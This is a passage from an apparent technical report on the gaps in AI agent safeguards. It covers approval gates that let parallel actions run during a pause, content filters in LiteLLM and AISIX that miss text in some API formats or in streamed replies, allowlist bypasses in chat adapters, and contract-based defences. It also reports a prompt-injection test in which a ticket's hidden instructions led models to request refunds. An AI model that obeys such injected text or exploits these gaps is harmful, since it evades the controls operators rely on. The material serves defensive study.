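The result for those 363 actions is reassuring because it means LangGraph's gate holds the action placed behind it. The problem is with actions that do not go through the gate. In the refund example, the refund waits for approval, but the agent still sends an email that makes sense only if someone approves the refund. An operator can prevent this by making the email depend on the refund or by requiring approval for both.

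A faster response from the operator doesn't help. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran every time. In a separate demonstration, the parallel action sent a real web request 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection arrived. An Approve button that appears instantly on Slack therefore gives no more protection against this fault than a typed command on IRC.

### One name, several behaviours

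The frameworks differed much more on resuming, cancellation and timeouts. The table lists the versions Khan tested and shows whether an action took effect when it shouldn't have. A dash means Khan reports no comparable result.

| Framework | Beside an approval gate | Again after resuming | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | On threads only | Yes |
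| LlamaIndex Workflows, core 0.14.23 | Yes | No | On threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, core 1.10.0 | Yes | No | On threads only | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | On threads only | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | – | – | On threads | Before a late timeout error |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both versions of LangGraph repeat work because they resume a paused step from its beginning. If a step charges a card and then asks whether to ship the order, approving the shipment charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a developer who has read it can put the charge after the approval, or give the payment service a key that lets it recognise a repeated request. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by keeping a record of completed work.

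Cancellation depends on how each tool runs. In Python, a tool can run as a coroutine or on a separate thread. A coroutine is a function that hands control back to the program at certain points, and the program can stop it at one of those points. The program has no comparable way to stop a thread, so a tool running on one continues after the caller receives confirmation that the run is over.

LangGraph's cancellation guarantee depends on the language. Khan gave the Python and JavaScript versions the same kind of task, written without threads. The Python version cancelled it cleanly. The JavaScript version acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect, because JavaScript's promises, its standard way of representing unfinished work, can't be interrupted. A team that moves an agent from Python to JavaScript can still request cancellation, but has a weaker guarantee that the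 action will stop.

OpenAI's kit stops coroutines at the deadline and doesn't allow timeouts on tools it can't stop, so the developer learns about the limit while writing the code. CrewAI lets the tool finish before reporting that time ran out, which keeps the caller waiting past the deadline. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan used a deadline from the surrounding Python program. That deadline reported a timeout while the tool kept working.

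A false report that an action has stopped can do more damage than no report. If a payment tool appears to time out and every message on the operator's screen suggests that the payment failed, a person or program will often try again. If the original payment went through, the customer then pays twice.

### How often models trigger the fault

The parallel-action fault occurs only when a model requests several actions at once. To see whether real models do this, Khan ran four models 100 times each on three tasks already known to produce the pattern. A parallel action ran during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs on LangGraph's Python version: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current models.

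The experiment's design also makes this number hard to apply to a real agent. Khan recorded whether the model requested a consequential action, such as a transfer, in the same turn as a harmless lookup. The test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action always ran during the pause, as expected from the scheduling rule. If the approval had been attached directly to the transfer, only the lookup would have run early. The 215 runs therefore measure how often these models made parallel requests on selected tasks, in a workflow designed to make such requests cause a failure.

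The more dangerous pattern is when a model requests two consequential actions in one turn and only one requires approval. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and it requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose the jobs because they needed two such actions, so the results don't show how often this happens in an ordinary workload.

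Ordinary benchmark tasks gave a much lower rate. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In 431 turns that used tools, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 recorded sets of tool calls that included a consequential action. None of these sets also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude always requested them one at a time. Both models had opportunities to combine actions, since the reference solutions for 60 of the 165 tasks need at least two.

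An attacker can make the pattern more common. In another of Khan's tests, a support ticket contained hidden instructions to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. This test used the same arrangement of branches, so it has the same limitation, but it shows that a low rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hostile ones.

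The model interface can also change how often a model makes parallel tool calls. Khan first reached Llama 3.3 70B through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, and saw almost no parallel calls. Through another provider, Together, the same model made parallel calls in 57 of the 63 runs in which it used the consequential tool on a cleanup task. On OpenRouter, Llama still made only one call at a time after Khan removed the consequential tool, so the low rate there didn't come from caution. An operator who changes only the provider could therefore expose a fault already in the framework.

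### How far the measurements reach

No framework in the study formally promises clauses B1 to B4. Khan infers them from feature names, documentation and advice for developers. For instance, LangGraph's documentation says its feature lets you "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which a reader could easily take to mean the whole graph. Khan calls such cases mismatches between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs. The workflow engine Temporal also lets a parallel action run while another branch waits for approval, but Khan doesn't count this as a mismatch because Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that the action will wait.

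It is fair to treat the approval results as a matter of interpretation. Many developers want independent branches to keep running, and stopping all of them for every prompt would make agents slower. This is harder to argue for the cancellation and timeout results, because the caller has received a message that the work is over.

There is little evidence from real use. Khan found 13 relevant incidents in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work, two involved cancellation, and five involved several approval requests pending at once. None of those last five reports described an action running while a person was still deciding. Such cases could go unnoticed, since an operator who rejects one action has little reason to check whether another ran, but the reports don't show that they happen.

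The study compares frameworks and language runtimes, not the Slack and Telegram adapters of a single framework, and OpenClaw wasn't among the six. The study therefore can't show that an approval works on one chat app and fails on another. Its finding that parallel actions run during a pause applies to every chat app connected to the affected framework, because the runtime starts those actions whichever app displays the prompt.

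The cancellation results come closer to an uneven guarantee across adapters, since a tool connection is also an adapter. Three of the Python frameworks stopped a tool written as a coroutine but not one running on a thread. If an operator connects a calendar through a coroutine tool and a payment service through a threaded one, the same Stop command works on the calendar but may fail on the payments. Neither the command nor its confirmation message shows the difference. To find it, the operator has to cancel a harmless test action on each connection while it is running, then check whether the action took effect in the outside service. Khan's own fix, SoundGate, requires each action to get permission from a separate program first, so it doesn't rely on the framework to stop the tool.

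## Content filters across model interfaces

An approval gate controls what an agent does, but an operator may also want to keep customers' card numbers from reaching the model or passwords from appearing in its replies. A content filter can do this only if it finds the text, and the text's location depends on the model interface.

Many operators connect their agents to models through a model gateway, a server that accepts requests in several API formats, translates them for many providers and returns the replies. An API format specifies the fields in a request or reply. LiteLLM's *llms-full.txt* describes LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, as a way to call more than 100 models through OpenAI's format. LiteLLM also accepts other formats, including Anthropic's.

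A gateway is a convenient place for filters because an operator can send every model request through it, whichever provider the agent uses. LiteLLM calls its filters guardrails, and many of them send text to an outside service, such as Lakera or Amazon's Bedrock, for a decision. A filter can check a request before or during the model call, or check the reply afterwards. An operator who names a filter and switches it on can easily assume that it works the same way for every request.

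### One sentence in three formats

Suppose a user types "Send the report to ana@example.com" and the operator has a filter that removes email addresses. The table shows where each of three formats puts that sentence and other text a filter might need to check. It is based on LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* and */responses*, except for the tool output row, which is based on API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for another gateway, AISIX.

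| Text | Chat Completions (OpenAI) | Responses (OpenAI) | Messages (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentence | `content` of an entry in `messages` | `input`, as plain text or in an `input_text` block | Text block in `messages` |
| Developer's instructions | System entry in `messages` | `instructions` | Top-level `system` field |
| Tool output | Tool entry in `messages` | `function_call_output` item | `tool_result` block |
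| Model's reply | `choices[].message.content` | `output_text` block in `output` | `content` |

A filter written for Chat Completions looks in `messages`. A Responses request puts the user's sentence in `input` instead, so the filter finds nothing. Let T(r) be the set of texts that the filter extracts from request r. Then:

The filter blocks r only if some t in T(r) breaks a rule.

If T(r) is empty, the filter has no text to check, so it allows the request regardless of what the user wrote. The result looks the same as for a harmless request.

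Refusing every request with an empty T(r) would also block legitimate requests that contain only an image. On its pass-through routes, which forward requests in the provider's own format, AISIX instead scans the whole request body if it recognises the format but extracts no text. This catches more, but the filter then also checks field names and technical identifiers, which can cause false alarms. According to API7, AISIX's built-in filter for personal data can't edit requests on these routes, so if the operator has set it to mask matches rather than block the request, AISIX forwards the original text.

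The Chat Completions format can store the same text in `content` as a single string or as a list of parts. According to a proposed fix for NeMo Guardrails, a filtering toolkit from NVIDIA (2026), lists could defeat the toolkit's content-safety checks. In some longer conversations, a list also crashed the program. The crash was easier to notice, since a conversation continues even when a check is weakened. The fix adds one function that joins the text parts and uses it wherever the toolkit reads a user's message.

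### What version 1.90.4 restored

Eight content filters in LiteLLM could not inspect and redact request text in the Responses format as they did for Chat Completions: AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and LiteLLM's own secret detection for enterprise customers. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* announces a fix to the shared functions that extract text for these filters. The functions now recognise the Responses format's text blocks and its items for messages, tool calls and tool output.

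LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* more precisely describes the filters as "scanning an empty payload" before the repair, so they ran but had no text to check. An operator who only confirmed that the filter had run would have missed the problem. The note also mentions text from tools, which matters for agents because a tool may return a web page or file that a stranger wrote.

The eight filters shared their extraction code, so one repair fixed a mistake that had affected all of them. But the maintainers had to add the repair to two release series. Version 1.90.4 had it and the newer 1.91.2 didn't, so an operator who upgraded from one to the other would have lost the protection again.

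Both release notes describe the change as restoring coverage, but neither gives the version in which LiteLLM lost it. The gap existed in 1.90.3 and 1.91.2, the releases just before the repairs. It can't be older than version 1.63.8, the first to support the Responses format. Some filters may never have had the coverage. An earlier edition of LiteLLM's documentation stated that Lakera v2 supported only Chat Completions, so the change may have added coverage for that filter rather than restored it. An operator checking old logs can't assume that requests were safe before any particular release.

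The repair also left differences between formats. LiteLLM's developers tested Lakera v2 on version 1.110.3 and found that it screened users' text in all three formats in the table. Its reply check covers only complete Chat Completions replies, not those in the Responses and Anthropic formats. The request check also skips Anthropic's `system` field. For Responses requests, LiteLLM includes `instructions` in the text it prepares for Lakera, but in the test a request with flagged text only in that field still reached the model provider. The documentation therefore describes blocking on that field alone as unverified.

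The feature table on LiteLLM's general page for the Responses format lists filters as supported for "input and output text (non-streaming only)". An operator who reads that page and chooses Lakera would expect it to check complete Responses replies, but according to the Lakera page, it doesn't. The general claim may be true of other filters.

### Text the filter can read but not replace

Anthropic's format caused a similar problem with tool output. LiteLLM's general interface for outside filters looked for text in Anthropic requests under the key `text`. A `tool_result` block keeps its text under `content`, so filters that relied on this interface never received it. *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks* (Anai-Guo, 2026) proposed reading that field too.

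The proposal, opened on 3 June, at first solved only half of the problem. An automated review found that after a filter removed sensitive text, LiteLLM would write the cleaned version to `text` but leave the original in `content`. A filter that blocked whole requests would have worked, but one that redacted them would have appeared to succeed while the model still received the sensitive text. Anai-Guo then changed the code to record where each piece of text came from, so that LiteLLM could put the cleaned version back in the same place.

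Another automated reviewer found the opposite fault: the proposed code would have sent Anthropic tool output to the filter even if the operator had excluded it. LiteLLM's setting for excluding tool output applies to messages with the role `tool`, but Anthropic puts tool output inside a user message. A new format can therefore break extraction, redaction and exclusions separately, and a test that only checks whether a filter blocks a forbidden word would catch only the extraction failure.

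### Streamed and complete replies

A model can return a reply all at once or stream it in chunks as it generates them. LiteLLM handles the two cases with separate functions, and until March 2026 only one of those functions ran certain filters.

In LiteLLM, an operator can attach a filter to a particular model, for example to check replies from a model with access to medical records. Before running a filter on a reply, LiteLLM looks for the filter's name in a list stored with the request. michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, found that the function for complete replies, unlike the one for streamed replies, didn't add the model's filters to this list. LiteLLM therefore skipped those filters on complete replies without an error, unless the request itself had named them.

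Pull request 23774 added the missing step in five lines. It also added eight tests of the code that builds the list and two of the function for complete replies, which check that the model's filter runs and that an unrelated filter doesn't. LiteLLM's maintainers merged the change on 18 March. An earlier repair had corrected the same setting only for filters that run before the model call, so the developers had fixed one place that needed this step without finding all the others.

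Operators could easily have missed this fault in testing. Chat windows usually stream replies, while a nightly job that summarises documents may use complete ones. An operator who tried a forbidden phrase in a chat window would have seen the filter work, even though it wasn't checking the nightly job's replies.

Streamed replies are normally harder to filter, because a forbidden phrase can be split between two chunks. To check a streamed reply reliably, a gateway must hold back the chunks, assemble the reply and scan it. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes this as the default for Bedrock's filter. The user sees nothing until the scan finishes, and then the whole reply arrives at once.

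Operators who find this too slow can let the text through as it arrives and scan the finished reply. The filter can then still end the stream with an error and record the violation, but the user has already read the text. The documentation calls this "detect-and-log, not prevention". Operators can also scan during the stream, by default after every fifth chunk. Each scan covers all the text so far, so the amount of scanning grows quickly. For a reply of n chunks, scanned after every k chunks, where k divides n, the total is:

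k + 2k + … + n = n(n + k) / 2k chunks.

If a reply has 500 chunks and Bedrock scans after every fifth, it scans 25,250 chunks' worth of text, about 50 times the length of the reply. This cost gives operators a reason to scan only at the end. Operators can truthfully say the filter is on in all of these arrangements, but only the default keeps all flagged text from reaching the user.

A gateway also needs a rule for streams it can't assemble. LiteLLM's connection to Model Armor, Google's filtering service, used to release such streams unscanned on Chat Completions. According to LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1*, the gateway now refuses them and returns an error in the format the client expects. Setting `fail_on_error` to false restores the old behaviour, with a warning.

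Fiddler, which supplies a filter for LiteLLM, warns that versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` in its configuration but ignore it. An operator who copied a current configuration to an older installation would see no error and could wrongly believe they had chosen how the filter handles failures.

AISIX also refuses a stream if a blocking filter is holding it back and the gateway is left with nothing it can scan. It can still release parts of a stream that it can scan. If a chunk is valid JSON, the standard data format for these messages, but describes an event type that AISIX doesn't recognise, the gateway passes it on unchecked when using the Responses or Anthropic format. API7 says rejecting these chunks would break replies that currently work. This is a reasonable compromise, but text in a provider's new event type can get past the filter until API7's developers add support for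 it.

### Replies labelled as requests

A filter may receive the right text and still apply the wrong rules. Bedrock's filter takes a label with each text, INPUT (a request) or OUTPUT (a reply), because an operator may want different rules for each. For example, a company may let customers type people's names but forbid the agent from revealing any.

shivamrawat1, in *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, reported that one of LiteLLM's functions for calling Bedrock always used INPUT, even for replies. A rule that applied only to output would then have had no effect on a reply sent this way. Bedrock would have scanned the correct text and returned a valid result for the wrong set of rules, so a check for empty scans wouldn't have detected the fault.

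The proposed fix, pull request 26144, chooses the label based on whether the text is a request or a reply. The faulty LiteLLM function already received a value that marked the text as a reply. LiteLLM's general interface for outside filters passes on the same distinction, as "request" or "response".

LiteLLM's current documentation describes streamed replies as receiving an OUTPUT scan, which fits the proposal, but it doesn't specify the version in which every reply began to get the correct label. Operators with output-only rules can test this by requesting a reply that breaks one of them, once with streaming and once without. The request should leave out the forbidden text, because an input rule could otherwise block it and make the output check appear to work.

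### Gaps in the manual

LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints forward requests to a provider's own API, which is useful for features that LiteLLM doesn't translate. Its developers chose to leave content filters off by default on these endpoints. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*, a request "skips the guardrail flow entirely" unless the operator configures filters for that endpoint. Once the operator does so, LiteLLM also runs the filters set for the organisation, the team and the access key.

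This default has some justification. LiteLLM can't locate the text in an unfamiliar API's requests and replies, so when filters are on, it sends the filters the entire request or reply unless the operator selects particular fields. That can be slow and can produce false alarms. But selecting fields can create another gap by leaving some text unchecked. In the documentation's example, the endpoint ranks documents by how well they match a query. If the operator selects only `query`, the filter doesn't check the documents, which may come from outside the company.

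As with OpenClaw's group commands, the manual helps only those who read it, and requests to a pass-through endpoint go unfiltered either way. An operator who set a filter for the whole organisation last year may not know that a colleague has just added such an endpoint, and the colleague may assume that the filter covers it.

The page also can't show whether a particular installation is affected, but LiteLLM could detect this. It could refuse to start if an organisation has filters but one of its pass-through endpoints has no filter setting, and require the operator to write "none" to leave that endpoint unfiltered. This would break existing installations at first, but leaving an endpoint unfiltered would become an explicit decision that someone can review.

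LiteLLM already does something similar for two Bedrock options, which scan tool calls and tool descriptions. It refuses to load a filter that combines either option with a mode that would never run the scan. It is less strict with Lakera. Operators can ask LiteLLM to add a warning for the model when Lakera flags a request, and LiteLLM accepts this setting even if the filter runs alongside the model call, when it can't add the warning. If Lakera then flags something other than personal data, LiteLLM logs a warning and lets the request through unchanged.

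AISIX runs no filters on its file routes, whatever the operator has configured, and API7 warns that "[t]elemetry does not report the gap." The usage record for an upload has empty filter fields and no marker that the gateway skipped the check. AISIX does scan the request that starts a batch job, but in OpenAI's batch system the prompts are in a file uploaded earlier. LiteLLM can check each prompt in such a file, remove the ones a filter blocks and submit the rest. An operator who switched from LiteLLM to AISIX and recreated the same filters would lose this check.

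### Tools that filters don't cover

OpenAI's Agents SDK, one of the frameworks in Khan's study, has a similar difference among tools. Its tool guardrails can block a tool call or replace the tool's output. *Guardrails*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version, states that they "run for every tool invocation", but then limits them to function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or to the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

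Hosted tools are hard to cover because they run on the provider's servers, where the developer's code can't stop a call before it starts. But the shell tool can run on the developer's own machine, where the SDK could in principle send its commands through the same filters, so this gap seems to be a design choice. The gap is significant because a shell command can do more damage than most functions a developer would write.

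OpenAI's guide says that filters attached to a whole agent "don't run everywhere". Input filters run only for the first agent in a chain, and output filters only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a research agent passes its work to a writing agent, which passes it to an editor, neither kind of filter runs for the writer. The developer has to rely on filters attached to the writer's tools, and those don't cover the handoff to the editor. The guide's Japanese edition explains that handoffs are presented to the model as functions, but the SDK processes them separately.

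Whether a filter covers a tool can also depend on how the developer connects it. Arcjet, a security company that compares its own product with OpenAI's, reports that tool guardrails can cover tools converted from a local MCP server but not hosted MCP tools. A developer who moves a customer database from a local connection to a hosted one could therefore keep the same tools but lose their filters. To keep the filters, the developer could write a function tool that calls the database and attach them to it.

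## What a shared interface contract can enforce

Most of the faulty adapters described so far met their framework's interface. They loaded, received events and delivered replies, but the interface didn't cover the part that failed. An interface contract sets out the operations an adapter must provide and the behaviour it must guarantee. The weakest contracts list only the required operations and the types of their inputs and results. Stronger ones also specify what each operation must achieve. The strongest contracts use the code's structure to prevent developers from writing the unsafe call.

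### Operations and types

*Channel Plugins*, a set of notes on OpenClaw's source code, describes the interface that 38 messaging extensions implement. The interface is a type in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks types before the program runs. The type has about 20 parts, but an adapter must supply only three: its configuration, its name and icon, and a list of the features it supports. The rest are optional, including `security`, the part for verifying senders.

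Optional parts make sense for features. If an SMS adapter omits `threading`, the agent can't use threads there. But if an adapter omits `security`, the type allows the framework to admit everyone, apply its own default policy or refuse to run the channel. OpenClaw's shared code from April defaulted safely to pairing when the direct-message policy was missing, but this protected only adapters that called it. If `security` were required and had an explicit value for "none", a developer would have to write the choice down, and a reviewer could search for it.

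The Nextcloud Talk repair removed "name" from the function's return type. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the compiler then rejects any code that still tests for "name", so the developers didn't have to find every such place by hand.

The compiler can't distinguish a Nextcloud display name from an ID, though, because both are text. If a developer passed `actor.name` where the function expects `actor.id`, the code would compile and the old fault would return. The new type also doesn't affect adapters that were compiled before the change and never rebuilt.

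### Promised behaviour

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) compares a call between two pieces of software to hiring a courier in Paris. The client supplies a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the caller must satisfy a precondition before the call, and the called routine must satisfy a postcondition by the time it finishes. An invariant is a condition that every operation on an object must preserve. The caller is at fault if a precondition fails, and the routine is at fault if a postcondition fails.

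For an allowlist check, the precondition could be that the identifier comes from a verified event and that its holder can't change it. The postcondition could be that the check returns "allowed" only if that identifier is in the operator's list for this kind of chat. The old Nextcloud function broke the postcondition because it also admitted people by name. An adapter that passes a display name as an ID breaks the precondition.

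Meyer wanted only one party to be responsible for each condition, because duplicate checks add code and therefore bugs. In Eiffel, the programming language built around these ideas, run-time checking of conditions is mainly for debugging, and developers can switch it off. This works well if one team writes both sides of the call, but it is risky if strangers supply the input or outside developers write the caller. A shared authorization function should therefore check whatever it can itself. Meyer also noted that when several processes run at once, a condition can become false between the check and the call. An agent has this problem if an operator removes someone from the allowlist while that person's message is waiting in a queue.

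Sibling adapters are meant to be interchangeable, at least for the settings they share. Meyer treats a replacement routine as a subcontractor, which may accept more than the original contract requires or deliver more than it promises, but may not demand more or deliver less. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, state the general rule. A subtype is a more specific version of a type, as a Slack channel is of a channel. If φ(x) is a property that one can prove about objects x of type T, then:

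φ(y) should be true for every object y of type S, where S is a subtype of T.

If a framework promises that every channel with an allowlist admits a sender only if the sender's stable identifier is in the operator's list, that promise must hold for Slack, Telegram and every other adapter. An adapter that also accepts names isn't a proper subtype of such a channel, even if all its operations have the right types. Liskov and Wing give the example of a stack and a queue. Both can have `put` and `get` operations with identical types, but a stack returns the newest item and a queue the oldest, so a program written for one will probably fail with the other.

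They also require a subtype to preserve history properties, which relate an earlier state to a later one. A useful history property for an allowlist is:

If the operator's list is the same at times s and t, the adapter admits the same accounts at both times.

Username matching breaks this rule when a username is transferred to a different account. Looking up names at startup breaks it when the adapter restarts and finds a different account. A contract that covers only one check at one moment would miss both problems.

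Ordinary compilers don't verify promises of this kind. Unless developers prove them or test for them, φ is only a sentence in the documentation.

### An event that only one function can create

Some promises can be built into the structure of the program. In the following design, the agent accepts only an `AuthorisedEvent`, and only the shared function `authorise` can create one:

```
type ChannelType = DIRECT or GROUP or UNKNOWN

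authorise(origin: VerifiedOrigin, sender: StableId,
          channel: ChannelType, text):
    if channel is UNKNOWN:
        return Refused("channel type unknown")
    list = operatorAllowlist(origin.account, channel)
    if sender not in list:
        return Refused("sender not listed")
    return new AuthorisedEvent(sender, channel, text)

agent.run(event: AuthorisedEvent)
```

`VerifiedOrigin` records that the request had a valid signature or arrived over an authenticated connection to the platform. The adapter supplies the facts about the event, while the shared function fetches the operator's list, so the adapter can't pass in a different one.

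This design would have prevented PraisonAI's mention fault, because the unchecked mention handler would have had no `AuthorisedEvent` to pass to the agent. In a statically typed language, the code wouldn't have compiled. Python's type checking is optional, so `agent.run` would have to reject other values at run time. Either way, a developer who adds a handler for a new kind of event has to call `authorise` before the agent can act on it.

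Every other route to the model needs the same restriction. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) describes how an excluded Slack user's button press could add text to an active session. A rule that covered only `agent.run` might not prevent this, so the session's queue must also accept only an `AuthorisedEvent`.

The contract makes adapters handle a missing field explicitly. When a Mattermost event arrives without a channel type, the adapter must supply one of the three values, and `authorise` refuses `UNKNOWN`. A developer could still write "if the type is missing, use DIRECT", and the compiler would accept it, but a reviewer can spot that line more easily than a missing check.

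The design stops changeable names only if the adapter labels identifiers correctly. A developer can still write `StableId(actor.name)`. OpenClaw's published type definitions have labels for this purpose, including "stable-id", "username", "email" and "phone", and they let plugins add their own. The labels make a developer consider which kind of identifier the code uses. But a compiler can't check whether Nextcloud lets people edit a field, so somebody has to read the platform's documentation and choose the right label.

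A type can't supply a feature the platform lacks. If an IRC server has no proof of who owns a nickname, wrapping the nickname in `StableId` doesn't create any. The design also covers only incoming events, so it can't prevent link previews on a platform that fetches them and offers no way to turn them off.

### How close OpenClaw comes

OpenClaw's experimental access check resembles this design. An adapter sends the facts about an event to a shared function, then passes the exact result to the code that builds the agent's context. According to OpenClaw, a result meant for this purpose works only once, and only for the plugin instance, session and message it was created for. If a plugin copies an old result or builds a similar-looking object, the core treats it as untrusted.

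These safeguards mainly protect OpenClaw's record of who sent a message. A route without the shared check can pass the value "unsupported" in place of a result. OpenClaw's guide states that neither "unsupported" nor "unknown" ever means allowed, but it describes the one-time results as a tool for attribution and audit, which is weaker than requiring the agent to accept only those results.

OpenClaw also grades how well an identifier is proven:

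| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | A trusted connection ties this exact identifier to the sender |
| Asserted | A trusted party vouches for the sender, but not for this exact identifier |
| Unverified | The identifier is stable, but nobody has proved who owns it |
| Mutable | The identifier can change or be shared, like a display name |

The allowlist entry and the sender's identifier each have a grade, and the core uses the weaker of the two. By default it requires at least "asserted", so matching a display name correctly graded "mutable" isn't enough to admit a sender. The adapter's developer still assigns the grades. OpenClaw's guide states that the core doesn't check the facts the plugin reports with Slack or Discord, because only the plugin can see what arrived over the connection.

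### Would one identity function have prevented the bypasses?

The shared security interface that Suwansathit and colleagues recommend would specify, for each platform, which identity field users can't change, how to verify webhooks, and where the adapter may send credentials. They call this an organizational recommendation more than a technical one, because most of the fixes they studied only removed code.

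For identity, the paper suggests a function called `resolveAllowlistIdentity(platformMessage)`. It argues that if OpenClaw's developers had written and audited this function once, it "would have prevented all 13 bypass advisories" covered in the paper's close reading.

This is plausible for most of the 13. On Nextcloud Talk and Telegram, the adapter compared a changeable field with the list when a message arrived. If a function had returned only the stable field, the adapter would have had no name to compare. The function would still need separate code for each platform, and someone who chose the wrong field for Feishu would make the same mistake in a shared file. The main benefit is that one reviewer could compare the choices for all 15 platforms side by side.

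One of the 13 may be a different kind of fault. The paper's list includes an iMessage advisory, and OSV recorded an iMessage fault in February that let pairing approvals count towards the group allowlist. With that fault, the adapter could identify the right person and still use the wrong list. If this is the advisory the paper counted, an identity function wouldn't have prevented it, but a function like `authorise`, which also chooses the list, could have.

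The later Slack and Discord faults are harder to reconcile with the proposal. In February, OpenClaw made ID matching the default on both, roughly what the identity function would have done for incoming messages. But display names could still match allowlist entries on both until the May fixes, according to OSV's record for Slack and the US National Vulnerability Database's record for Discord.

If VPNCentral's account is right, the adapters checked stable IDs on each message but had converted listed names to IDs at startup. The proposed function takes a message as its input, so it would not have run during that conversion, which put the wrong person's ID in the list. When that person later sent a message, the function would have returned their correct ID, and the adapter would have found it in the list.

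`AuthorisedEvent` has the same weakness. The ID in the list would be a genuine `StableId`, but it would belong to someone the operator never meant to admit. Preventing this requires a rule for the list as well as for the sender. Only the operator may add an entry, and an adapter may not derive one from a name. The history property for allowlists covers this case, because the admitted accounts would change at a restart even though the operator's list had not.

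If SecureLayer7's account is correct, however, and the Slack adapter was still comparing display names as messages arrived, the proposed function would have stopped the fault. The published records don't show which account is correct. The later faults can't refute a claim about 13 earlier advisories, but they are good evidence that a shared function for identifying senders isn't enough to prevent this kind of fault in general. VPNCentral also describes a Zalo advisory in which changeable group names matched the allowlist, and a function that identifies only senders wouldn't cover group names.

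### Declaring what an adapter supports

A contract can't guarantee every control on every channel, because some platforms can't support them all. Liskov and Wing discuss a similar problem with integers. A program written for 64-bit integers may rely on calculations that would fail with 32-bit integers, so the 32-bit type isn't a proper subtype of the 64-bit type. They suggest grouping such types under a broader one that guarantees only what all of them can do. For chat adapters, the broader type might guarantee only text delivery, and each adapter would declare its other capabilities separately.

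A capability declaration is a framework-readable list of what an adapter supports. OpenClaw's plugin guide uses these declarations for message delivery and tells developers to declare a capability only when a contract test proves that the adapter produces the real effect on the platform.

Frameworks could use the same method for safety controls. Let R be the set of controls the operator requires on a channel, and let D(a, e) be the set that adapter a declares for entry point e. The framework starts the adapter only if:

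R ⊆ D(a, e) for every entry point e that is switched on.

Each entry point needs its own declaration. PraisonAI's Slack adapter could truthfully have declared an allowlist for messages, and a single declaration for the whole adapter would have hidden the lack of one for mentions. The framework should treat anything undeclared as unsupported, so that an old adapter with no declarations fails closed.

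Suppose an operator requires an allowlist and disabled link previews, but one adapter declares only the allowlist. The framework should leave that adapter off, report the missing control and start the others. If it did not start any adapters, an operator in a hurry might delete the requirement for every channel. The framework also has to check adapters again when the operator changes a setting or turns on a new kind of event, since an adapter may have been acceptable only under the old configuration.

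A false declaration can be worse than none, because an operator who sees a control listed as supported by an adapter has less reason to test it.

### Contracts along the whole path

A request usually passes through several components, and one of them can lose or change a fact that another depends on. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, propose contracts for the whole path. The two founded the security company ZAST.AI and published the paper in September. They write the contract for component i as:

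C_i = (A_i, G_i, P_i, M_i).

A_i is what the component assumes about its input, and G_i is what it guarantees about its output. P_i lists the fields it must leave unchanged, and M_i describes the changes it may make to other fields. Two components can be connected safely only if the first guarantees what the second assumes and each changed field comes with evidence that the change was permitted.

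In the CONTINUITY example, a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter must then replace that label with a bank account number. If it inserts an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature is valid and the operation is still an approved kind of payment. A permit issued after that step would approve the attacker's account too. CONTINUITY requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that links merchant 9 to that account number. The adapter can't create this statement itself, so the verifier rejects the payment.

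The system also limits where authority can come from. Each task starts with a signed grant that sets out what the agent may do, and no later component can add to it. Text from an untrusted source, such as the amount on an invoice, can affect a protected field only if a trusted validator has approved that exact value for that use. The component that performs the action needs a single-use permit. This component checks again that the permit hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked the grant, which deals with the timing problem Meyer described.

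Zheng and Yang prove that, if all their conditions hold, every protected action has a valid chain of authorization, even if an attacker controls the model. To test the implementation, they defined 32 kinds of fault, such as a lost source label, a substituted destination or a reused permit. They tried 20 variations of each fault in each of four areas (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), making 2,560 attacks. A program inserted each attack directly, without a language model, so the results don't depend on a model refusing it.

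They compared CONTINUITY with six simpler arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| No control | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at a gateway | 96.9% |
| Gateway check that also traces sources | 84.4% |
| Permit tied to the final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway check and final permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The full system also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. Its median processing time was about 7 milliseconds, excluding time spent on the model, the network and permanent storage.

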